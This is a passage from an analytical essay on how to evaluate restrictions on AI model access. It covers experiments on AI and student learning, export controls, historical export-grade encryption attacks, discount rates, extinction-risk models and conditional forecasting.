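| No AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (+48%) | 0.27 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (+127%) | 0.32 (−1%, not significant) |

A headteacher would call a ban on GPT Base harmful if they judged it by practice scores, but helpful if they judged it by exam scores. The estimated 17% loss on the exam is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 30%. The exam directly followed the practice, so the experiment shows a reversal within one session but not whether the loss lasted.

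*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time when the researchers asked it for solutions. The researchers mainly blame reliance on the tool rather than its mistakes, because pupils did not lose significantly more on exam problems where GPT Base tended to get the logic of the matching practice problem wrong. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so a survey of satisfied users would have missed the effect.

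GPT Tutor is itself an access restriction, since it doesn't give pupils the answers, which they wanted most. It avoided nearly all of the exam loss and raised practice scores even further. Withholding answers may not explain all of this, though, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions and made fewer mistakes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal among American adults who solved fractions with the help of GPT-5 and then, without warning, had to do three problems alone. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these problems and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group and kept many in the AI group, where GPT-5 could solve the problems for them.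 A second experiment avoided this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. Participants had no money at stake in either experiment, so annoyance at losing the tool may explain part of the gap.

Other experiments have found gains instead. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI soon afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because more students in the AI group broke the rules on that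 test, but nobody did so on the second. Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other experiments, which found a gain on average.

The results may differ because people used AI in different ways. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, most AI users asked for explanations, and they appear to have kept much of their advantage. The few who let AI do the work had lost theirs a week later. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers did worst. Students chose how to use the tool in both experiments, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

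Contractor and Reyes also held study time fixed, whereas a student at home can let a chatbot finish the work and stop early. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for this in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. There was no such fall in supervised placement tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly under supervision fell by 25% (interval 2% to 44%). A student who would have got 60% right would now get about 53%.

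In the longest follow-up, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked 26,811 secondary pupils in China for 30 months and compared those who began using AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% for high school and 24% for college, but the full loss took about two years to appear. The pupils chose when to start, so some may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school.

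Lost skills also make a late restriction more harmful. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. That study was observational, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. But if the tool caused the decline, a regulator who withdrew it would leave patients worse off than if the hospitals had never had it.

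### Whether anyone uses the delay

How much a delay achieves depends on the kind of harm. Suppose attackers with a new model could exploit flaws in old software once, doing 60 units of damage. If the developer releases the model now, the attack comes in month 1. If the developer waits six months, it comes in month 7. A count that stops at month 6 shows 60 units averted, but a count that runs to month 12 shows none, because the attack was only postponed. If the owners repair 40% of the affected systems during the delay, and damage falls in proportion, the delay permanently averts 24 units. With a steady flow of harm, such as everyday fraud, a delay also prevents the losses criminals would have caused with the model during that time, even if nobody prepares.

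The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies this argument to cybersecurity. The think tank expects open models to match Mythos within a year, so it says restrictions help only briefly. It wants governments to spend the time and money on faster patching and sturdier systems. Its main evidence that this work is neglected is that the Trump administration, while tightening control over AI models, proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the federal agency that helps protect American networks.

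If restrictions draw money and attention away from defence, p is negative. If p were −1 in the example, the total would fall back to zero after 11.5 months instead of 13.3. But the proposed cut doesn't show that restrictions had this effect, because the administration might have proposed it without restricting any model. A government can also restrict a model and strengthen defence at the same time. Project Glasswing tried to do both, although open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports. The Stimson Center itself allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

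Much of the useful preparation doesn't require the restricted model. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A hospital can fix all of these with or without a delay, and only the extra work done because of the delay counts towards p. There may be less of this work than officials hope. A hospital manager who reads that the government has contained the danger may put off an expensive upgrade, whereas a wave of attacks on other hospitals would probably get it approved. The Stimson Center doesn't measure how restrictions affect defensive work.

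Preparation also wears off as organisations install new software and trained staff leave. In the example, the total stays positive if preparation keeps averting 4 units a month. If preparation works for only one year, the total peaks at +34 in month 18 and falls below zero after about 29 months.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

A company that loses access to a model may sign a contract with another supplier and stay with it after access returns. The first supplier's loss then lasts longer than the restriction.

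*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the June directive had this effect on foreign buyers. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These announcements show that rivals used the directive in their marketing, but not that anyone bought more from them. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the directive can at most have affected when and how it launched the model.

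Graylin and Rosenwasser do give one measured change. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The two figures may have different denominators, and the rise began long before June 2026, so it is little evidence of the directive's effect. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models far more easily than a bank can. Because the service measures traffic in tokens (pieces of text), a cheap model can have a large share of usage and a much smaller share of revenue.

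James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, but gives no figures. The Stimson Center is more cautious, saying that countries may turn to Chinese AI. To test these claims, researchers could compare how much foreign and American customers spent on American models before and after 12 June. Both groups lost access, but foreign customers had more reason to fear losing it again. The effect might not show for a year or more, since many customers can leave only when their contracts end.

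How much buyers lose by switching depends on their work. *Sovereign by necessity* reports a British and American government test of Kimi K3, the Chinese model released in July. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used that capability. For them, Kimi K3 may have been a closer substitute than it appeared in the test.

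Controls on AI chips have a longer record, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Chinese models have come closer to American ones since then. They think the controls may have helped by forcing China to build a cheaper and more independent industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that smugglers evade the controls and that the Chinese company DeepSeek made up for scarce hardware with more efficient methods.

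A narrowing gap is also consistent with controls that work, since it might have closed faster without them. Chatham House accepts evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Even the clearest sign of a lasting change in China is ambiguous. When the United States allowed limited sales of a better chip, the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Critics can attribute this to distrust created by the controls, but a government trying to build up its own industry might have done the same without them.

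The case for controls on models rests mainly on what happens if safeguards fail. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a hostile actor with a model like Mythos could gain real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. One successful attack on a payment system could cost more than years of lost subscriptions, and a company can win customers back. Lewis replies that the government published no evidence of such a danger and that China already claims similar tools. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but officials may have had evidence they didn't publish. The estimate also depends on whose outcomes are counted, because a subscription that moves from Anthropic to Z.ai is a loss for the United States but largely a transfer for the world.

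### Weak encryption that outlived its rules

Some side effects stay hidden until long after a restriction has ended. In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of encryption in exported software. Browsers and web servers therefore included "export-grade" modes with short keys, which a well-equipped intelligence agency could break. The government largely lifted these rules in 2000, but many programmers left the old modes in place so their software would still work with older products.

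In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit export-grade encryption. When a browser connects to a website, they first agree on a method of encryption. In the FREAK attack, someone who controls part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, changes the browser's request so that it asks for an export-grade key. The server sends one, and a browser with a particular bug accepts it even though it had asked for a stronger key. By 2015, breaking the key took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing. An attacker who broke it could read or alter what passed between the user and the website.

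The second attack, Logjam, used the same trick on another way of agreeing on keys and relied on a flaw in the protocol itself. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) needed a week of computing to prepare, then about a minute to break each connection. They estimated that they could have compromised connections to 7% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. The rules had been meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption, but Americans were exposed too.

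An evaluation in 2000 could have counted the intelligence gained from the weak keys and the sales lost by American companies. It would have missed both attacks, because nobody discovered them for another 15 years. The rules were only one cause, since FREAK also needed a bug in the browser, and website operators could have switched off the old modes at any time. Researchers demonstrated the attacks, but it is unclear how much damage anyone did with them.

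Restrictions on hosted AI models are less likely to leave such remnants, because the developer can lift the restrictions for everyone at once. The encryption rules had lasting effects because thousands of organisations had installed the weak modes on their own machines. A rule requiring developers to publish a deliberately weakened model for export would be more like the encryption rules.

### What early and late data can show

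An analyst who counts only the first months misses the effects that arrive later. In the opening example, the total rises by 7 units a month for six months. Someone who extended that trend would predict +148 at month 24, but the true total without preparation is −32.

Measuring a restriction's effects early can make it look better or worse than it is, depending on which effects come first. The June suspension stopped developers' work with Fable 5 the same evening, but any attack it prevented might have come weeks later, so an early estimate would make the suspension look worse than it was. An early estimate may make a chip control look better than it is, if buyers in China take years to develop their own suppliers. The studies of Italy's four-week block could detect a change in developers' output but not in what they eventually learned.

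Waiting for later data means getting results about models that developers have since replaced. Strömberg and colleagues needed about two years of AI use to see the full loss in entrance exams. If a new generation of models appears every four months, six will have appeared by then. The GPT-4 model that Bastani and colleagues tested in 2023 got about half of its maths answers wrong. A more accurate successor would probably mislead pupils less often, but it would also give them more reason to copy from it, so the exam loss could be larger or smaller.

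The comparison group also tends to disappear over time. Pupils whose school blocks one chatbot will find another within two years, and governments seldom leave a restriction unchanged for that long. The June suspension lasted only 19 days, and anyone measuring its effects in 2028 will have to separate them from the effects of every later rule and model.

Researchers can partly reduce this problem by finding early measures that predict the later outcome. In the Chinese data, homework time would have been a better choice than homework scores, which rose while exam scores fell. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished homework very quickly and scored highly on it, while users who took as long as non-users lost little. Researchers need to recheck any such measure with each new generation of models. Homework time may also stop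 predicting exam scores if schools start to judge pupils by it, because a pupil can easily leave the page open while a chatbot does the exercise.

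## Weighing near-term against long-term effects

Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and could list every effect of a restriction, early and late. They would still have to decide how much an effect in 30 years counts against one today. Take an invented restriction that costs 30 units of benefit now and averts 100 units of harm in 30 years. At a yearly discount rate r, its net effect in present terms is

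−30 + 100e^(−30r).

| Discount rate | Present value of the harm averted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | +70 |
| 1% | 74 | +44 |
| 3% | 41 | +11 |
| 7% | 12 | −18 |

The gain and the loss are equal at a discount rate of r = ln(100/30)/30, or about 4%. Two officials who agree on every fact will therefore disagree about the restriction if one discounts at 3% and the other at 7%. At the 35% rate in Commey's baseline, the averted harm would count for less than a hundredth of a unit.

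### Where a discount rate comes from

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928):

r = ρ + γg.

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

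If one more unit of consumption brings a benefit of c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c, and consumption grows in proportion to e^(gt), then the benefit of an extra unit shrinks in proportion to e^(−γgt). Multiplying by e^(−ρt) for pure time preference gives e^(−(ρ + γg)t), so the discount rate is ρ + γg.

The best-known dispute over these values concerns climate change. The Stern Review for the British government (2006) used a ρ of 0.1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus preferred a ρ of 1.5% and a γ of 2, which with 2% growth gives 5.5%. In the example above, the restriction is worth +36 at Stern's rate and −11 at Nordhaus's.

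Ramsey himself called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Someone's date of birth doesn't seem to affect how bad their suffering is, yet with a ρ of 1% a year, one death today is as bad as 148 deaths 500 years from now. Stern's ρ of 0.1% reflects the chance that humanity dies out first, which is a reason to doubt that later people will exist, not to care less about them.

Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments, because a government that accepts lower returns passes up projects that would leave later generations richer. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that a ρ of zero would require each generation to save an unreasonable share of its income, and that people may give their own generation some priority. Nordhaus's reply is strong when the government can invest the money and compensate the people harmed later. It is weaker when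 the harm is a death, and people's willingness to wait for their own benefits doesn't settle how much they may discount harm to others.

Deaths should be discounted at ρ alone. The formula includes γg because a dollar matters less to richer people, but being rich doesn't make someone's death matter less. If the 30 units and the 100 units in the example were all deaths, Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% would give a net effect of +34, whereas his full rate gave −11. Analysts who convert deaths into dollars have to raise the value of a life as incomes grow, or they will undervalue the later deaths.

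Uncertainty about the discount rate also gives more weight to distant effects. Suppose that 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right. The averted harm has a present value of 74 units at 1% and 12 at 7%, an average of 43, so the expected net effect of the restriction is +13. At the average rate of 4%, the restriction would only break even. Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998 about uncertain interest rates. It applies less easily to moral disagreement, since an official who thinks 7% is unjust has no obvious reason to include it in the average.

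### Growth against extinction

When the harm is human extinction, the answer also depends on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that a society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, but each year carries a risk δ of extinction. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

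where c₀ is present consumption, u(c) is the yearly welfare of a person who consumes c, and death counts as zero. If running the AI is worthwhile at all, the society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so the society should continue until v rises from 6 to 10. The table shows how long that takes, with present consumption set to 1.

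| γ | Value of a year of life | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a γ of 1, welfare rises without limit as people get richer, so a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a γ above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, so more consumption soon adds very little, while the lives at risk become more valuable. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, already below 6, and the society should not run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table is useful for showing how much the results depend on γ and δ, not as advice. The discount rate doesn't affect the results because Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

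In a second version of the model, adopting AI is a single gamble that raises growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-off risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk is 35% if γ is close to 1, 4.9% if it is 2 and 1.9% if it is 3. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because the benefit of longer lives isn't capped in the way the benefit of more consumption is.

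Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting from AI. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points. If AI has no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Part of this increase comes from his choice of numbers, which leave an effective discount rate of only 0.05% a year with AI, so the welfare of later people adds up to a very large total.

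Jones doesn't include the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma'* and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a cautious conclusion without any curvature of utility. Their planner cares only about expected output minus damage. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. In the simple case where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

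N − O > μλh × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)].

N and O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. The left-hand side is the extra output from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is, and h is the probability that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector from then on, with d as the damage relative to the new technology's output.

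As years pass without a disaster, μ falls. Acemoglu and Lensman start it at 20% and assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive and that half the sectors would be stuck. They discount at 4% a year and assume the old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies their condition to a sector whose damage would be three times its output. Gains and losses are multiples of what the old technology produces at that date.

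| Year | Growth of the new technology | Gain from switching | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6% | 0.13 | 0.44 | Wait |
| 40 | 2.6% | 0.27 | 0.19 | Switch |
| 40 | 3.8% | 1.05 | 1.72 | Wait |

The sector should wait longer to adopt the technology that improves faster, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At 3.8% growth, the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, so the total discounted damage becomes very large. Across the whole economy, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%. These results depend heavily on the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6% instead of 4%, the expected loss in the last row falls from 1.72 to 0.17, and the sector should switch.

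If sectors could always switch back, h would be zero, so the right-hand side would be zero too, and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The case for delay also requires that people learn about the danger while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, but acknowledge that early use may teach people more or increase the risk.

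### From adopting AI to granting access

Both models concern whether a society should develop or adopt AI, with one planner who decides for everybody. An access rule changes who can use one system while others remain available. To apply Jones's condition to such a rule, an analyst has to replace the total risk and growth from AI with the differences that the rule makes. A year of restriction is then worthwhile if

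(reduction in that year's extinction risk) × v > (reduction in that year's growth).

With v at 6, a rule that lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points for a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.017 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,000. If people can use substitutes for the restricted AI model, the rule lowers both growth and extinction risk by less. Jones's model treats lost growth as permanent, which overstates the loss if the economy catches up once the rule ends. It also leaves out people who use AI for defense, so the analyst would have to count against the rule any disaster that the restricted AI model would have helped to prevent.

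Acemoglu and Lensman come closer to an access rule with what they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage can adopt the technology when they choose, and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation whenever companies bear only part of the damage they cause. They don't establish how long the wait should be or which sectors belong outside the sandbox, and they assume that the restricted sectors can't get the technology elsewhere.

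### People who die during the wait

Waiting also costs lives if AI would have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that such an AI could cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then increase the expected lifespan of people alive today as long as the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

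(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%.

If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting can be better. Let p be the risk at the start, s the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom's best waiting time is

(1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its remaining value each year, the calculation gives a wait of almost nine years before launch, by which time the risk is still 32%. Adding a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait to about 15 years and lowers the risk at launch to 23%, because distant centuries of extra life count for less. Bostrom finds that discounting shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

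*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a laboratory that can pause. A month of delay is worthwhile if that month's research reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the world faces from existing systems during the month. This comparison leaves out ordinary deaths, which makes delay look more favorable than it does in Bostrom's.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. If future generations count too, extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of eight billion people, and the acceptable risk falls sharply. The mathematician Häggström objects to this omission in *Full speed ahead!* and argues that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone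 took that risk. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and concedes in a preface to the online version of his paper that this work might never get done.

His calculation also treats a 32% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 32% of people. Jones's model does the same, and Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse. The difference matters most to those who care about later generations, since survivors could have descendants.

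The relevant measure of an access restriction's harm is the number of deaths that the restricted users would have prevented with the model and could not prevent with a substitute. Bostrom's daily death toll is a poor measure of this. About 3.2 million people died worldwide during the 19-day suspension in June, but Fable 5 would have saved few of them, if any.

### The value of keeping a choice open

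A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why irreversibility matters even to a decision-maker who is neutral towards risk. Their example was whether to build on a wilderness that could never be restored. If better information may arrive later, preserving the wilderness has extra value because the owner can still act on that information.

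The same holds for weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication has a 70% chance of bringing a net gain of 50 units and a 30% chance of a net loss of 60. Publishing now has an expected value of

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 17.

If the developer instead spends a year on tests that reveal which case is true, the delay reduces the possible gain to 45. The developer then publishes only if the tests go well, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 45 = 31.5. Waiting is better by 14.5 units, although publishing now also has a positive expected value. A developer who waited a year and then published regardless would expect only 13.5. The remaining 18 of the 31.5 units come from being able to act on the results, and economists call this the quasi-option value.

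If the developer learns nothing from waiting, the delay brings losses and no benefit. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests have more than a 19% chance of giving an answer. Waiting is also less useful if a rival publishes an equivalent model before the tests are finished, since the harm then happens anyway. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to eight months on cyberattack tests, so a developer that plans a year of tests may lose the chance to prevent the harm about halfway through.

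Deaths during a delay are as irreversible as publishing weights, but they count as part of the loss from waiting, which is 5 units in the example. If many people would die, that loss could easily exceed 18. The deaths don't take away the developer's choice, because it can still publish the next day. Delay can limit later choices in other ways, though. Bostrom warns that a brief pause may turn into a permanent ban, and that a pause on AI training may lead to a more dangerous jump later if chips and algorithms keep improving.

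The argument is stronger for withholding weights than for blocking hosted access. Hosting a model provides many of the benefits of publishing its weights, and the company can learn from how people use it and still publish the weights later. But the company can't recall exploits that attackers have already written with the model, or text from it that rivals have used to train their own models.

Governments can also give themselves more options for later without restricting anyone. *Radical Optionality* recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whatever one expects of the technology, because governments may design rules badly if they act too early, and the rules may no longer work if they wait too long. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is less help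 against the kinds of disaster considered by Jones and by Acemoglu and Lensman, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage and nobody could claim compensation after human extinction.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these calculations include only effects that somebody thought of. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even small acts change who meets whom and which children are born, so their effects multiply for centuries. Lenman concluded that we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, and therefore have almost no idea which acts have the best consequences overall.

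A common reply is that effects nobody can foresee cancel out in expectation. Suppose a restriction has a foreseeable benefit of 40 units and will also, through chains of accidents, change the distant future by a million units for better or worse. If both directions are equally likely, the expected total is

40 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 40.

The restriction is about as likely to turn out badly as not, but its foreseeable benefit is still a reason to choose it. Lenman doubted that we can assign equal probabilities to outcomes just because we don't know which is more likely. Hilary Greaves defended the reply in *Cluelessness* (2016) for cases where every possible good distant effect is matched by an equally plausible bad one. For example, blocking one user's account could lead to the birth of a tyrant or prevent it, and there is no reason to expect one more than the other.

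Greaves argued that other cases, which she called complex cluelessness, don't have this symmetry. In these cases there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example was charity, where saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, with disputed consequences for later generations. Restricting advanced models to a few approved companies is similar. It may prevent a catastrophe while defences improve, or it may concentrate power, push users towards less careful developers and leave society less prepared. These possible effects are not symmetric, so nobody can assume that they cancel.

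Suppose that a catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm. Reasonable estimates of how much restricting access to AI changes the probability of that catastrophe range from −0.1 to +0.1 percentage points, and nobody can justify a narrower range. The long-term effect of the restriction is then worth between −100 and +100 units. Adding a near-term benefit of 40 units gives a total between −60 and +140, so the restriction could be beneficial or harmful overall. If the near-term benefit were 150 units, the total would be positive throughout the range.

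One response is to pick the most plausible probability anyway and act on it. Orthodox decision theory requires this, and officials do it whenever they approve a dam or a vaccine. But if one analyst's best guess is +0.01 points and an equally careful colleague's is −0.01, the decision depends on a difference that neither can defend. Another response is to keep the whole range of probabilities and allow any option that is best under at least one of them. This avoids false precision, but in the example with a near-term benefit of 40 it permits both restricting and not restricting. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that under the same rule, people who care about the very long run would have no reason to prefer an effective charity over an ineffective one.

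Tyler Cowen replied to Lenman in 2006 that very large foreseeable effects still count. If one option would cause a terrorist attack that kills a million people, uncertainty about the remote future is no reason to ignore the attack. His argument applies well to a restriction that clearly prevents a large attack, but for most restrictions, the dispute is over whether they prevent one at all.

Complex cluelessness also affects decisions that people justify by near-term effects. Blocking a function that makes sexual images of real people without their consent prevents harm this year, but it may also set a precedent for political censorship or for sensible regulation. An official who counts every effect for all time can't be sure that even this block is good overall. But the official can reasonably rely on a duty to protect the people whose images would be abused, or consider effects only as far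 ahead as the evidence reaches, and either approach supports the block.

That defence doesn't work for a restriction whose only justification is a better distant future. If its sponsors can't tell whether it makes an eventual catastrophe more or less likely, leaving out the distant effects leaves only the drawbacks. Discounting would also reduce the problem, since at a rate of 3% an effect in 300 years counts for about one part in 8,000. But someone who thinks later welfare matters just as much as present welfare can't adopt that rate merely because it makes the decision easier.

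## Forecasts and bounds for the world that did not happen

Officials comparing policies need an estimate of what would happen under each one. If no trial or natural experiment provides it, they can ask people for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of an outcome on the assumption that a given policy is in place. For example, an official might ask for the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year if the government restricts a new model and the chance if it doesn't, then treat the difference as the restriction's effect.

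Organisers normally grade forecasts once they know the outcome. A common grade, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of an attack scores 0.64 if the attack happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. But the government either restricts the model or leaves it alone, so organisers can grade only one forecast in each pair. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same limitation. A market conditional on a policy cancels all trades and refunds the money if the government doesn't adopt that policy.

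### Correct forecasts that mislead

Suppose that new models are equally likely to bring high or low danger, and that the government usually restricts the dangerous ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government restricts | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of an incident with the restriction | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of an incident without it | 30% | 4% |

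The restriction lowers the risk in both columns. Now consider a forecaster who knows the whole table but not which kind of model comes next. Nine in ten restricted models are dangerous, so the correct forecast for a restricted model is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%.

Nine in ten unrestricted models are fairly harmless, so the correct forecast for them is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%.

Over many models, both forecasts would match the recorded outcomes. An official who took the difference between them as the effect of restriction would conclude that restricting a model nearly triples the risk. In fact, the average risk would be 11% if every model were restricted and 17% if none were.

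The forecasts mislead because a restriction is evidence of danger as well as a protection against it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes this objection to futarchy, a proposal to let conditional markets choose policies, and illustrates it with vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so the comparison greatly overstates the vitamin's effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had earlier shown how a society that followed such markets could pick the worse policy.

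The problem disappears if forecasters know as much about the danger as the government does, because they then learn nothing new from its decision. But officials kept their evidence for the June directive secret, so a forecaster could reasonably have inferred from the order that they had seen something alarming.

### Changing the question

Organisers can specify the danger level in the question. Forecasters then answer 20% with a restriction and 30% without for high danger, and 2% and 4% for low danger. An official who thinks the two levels equally likely gets the right average reduction of 6 percentage points. But the definition of "high danger" has to cover everything the government reacts to. Suppose the question relies on a public safety test that identifies the danger level correctly 80% of the time, while the government knows the true level. The correct forecasts are then 19.5% with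 a restriction and 12.0% without among models that the test rates as dangerous, and 14.5% and 4.7% among the rest, so the restriction still looks harmful in both groups.

Adding conditions helps only if they capture what the test missed, and it multiplies the number of questions. Three yes-or-no conditions and two policies produce 16 questions, and organisers can grade only one of them.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Their example is a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when deaths are rising. If the mandate starts immediately, the forecaster doesn't have to imagine what led to it.

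This question still needs a baseline, and Karger and colleagues mostly compare the forecast under the policy with an ordinary forecast, which includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy anyway. In the example of the restricted models, the ordinary forecast is 12.4%. Restricting every model lowers the risk by only 1.4 points from that forecast, because the government would have restricted most of the dangerous ones anyway, but by 6 points compared with never restricting. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest adding a third question, about a world in which the government does not act immediately.

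### Leaving some decisions to chance

A government could also decide some cases by lottery, so that restriction in those cases does not depend on danger. The correct forecasts for those cases alone are 11% and 17%.

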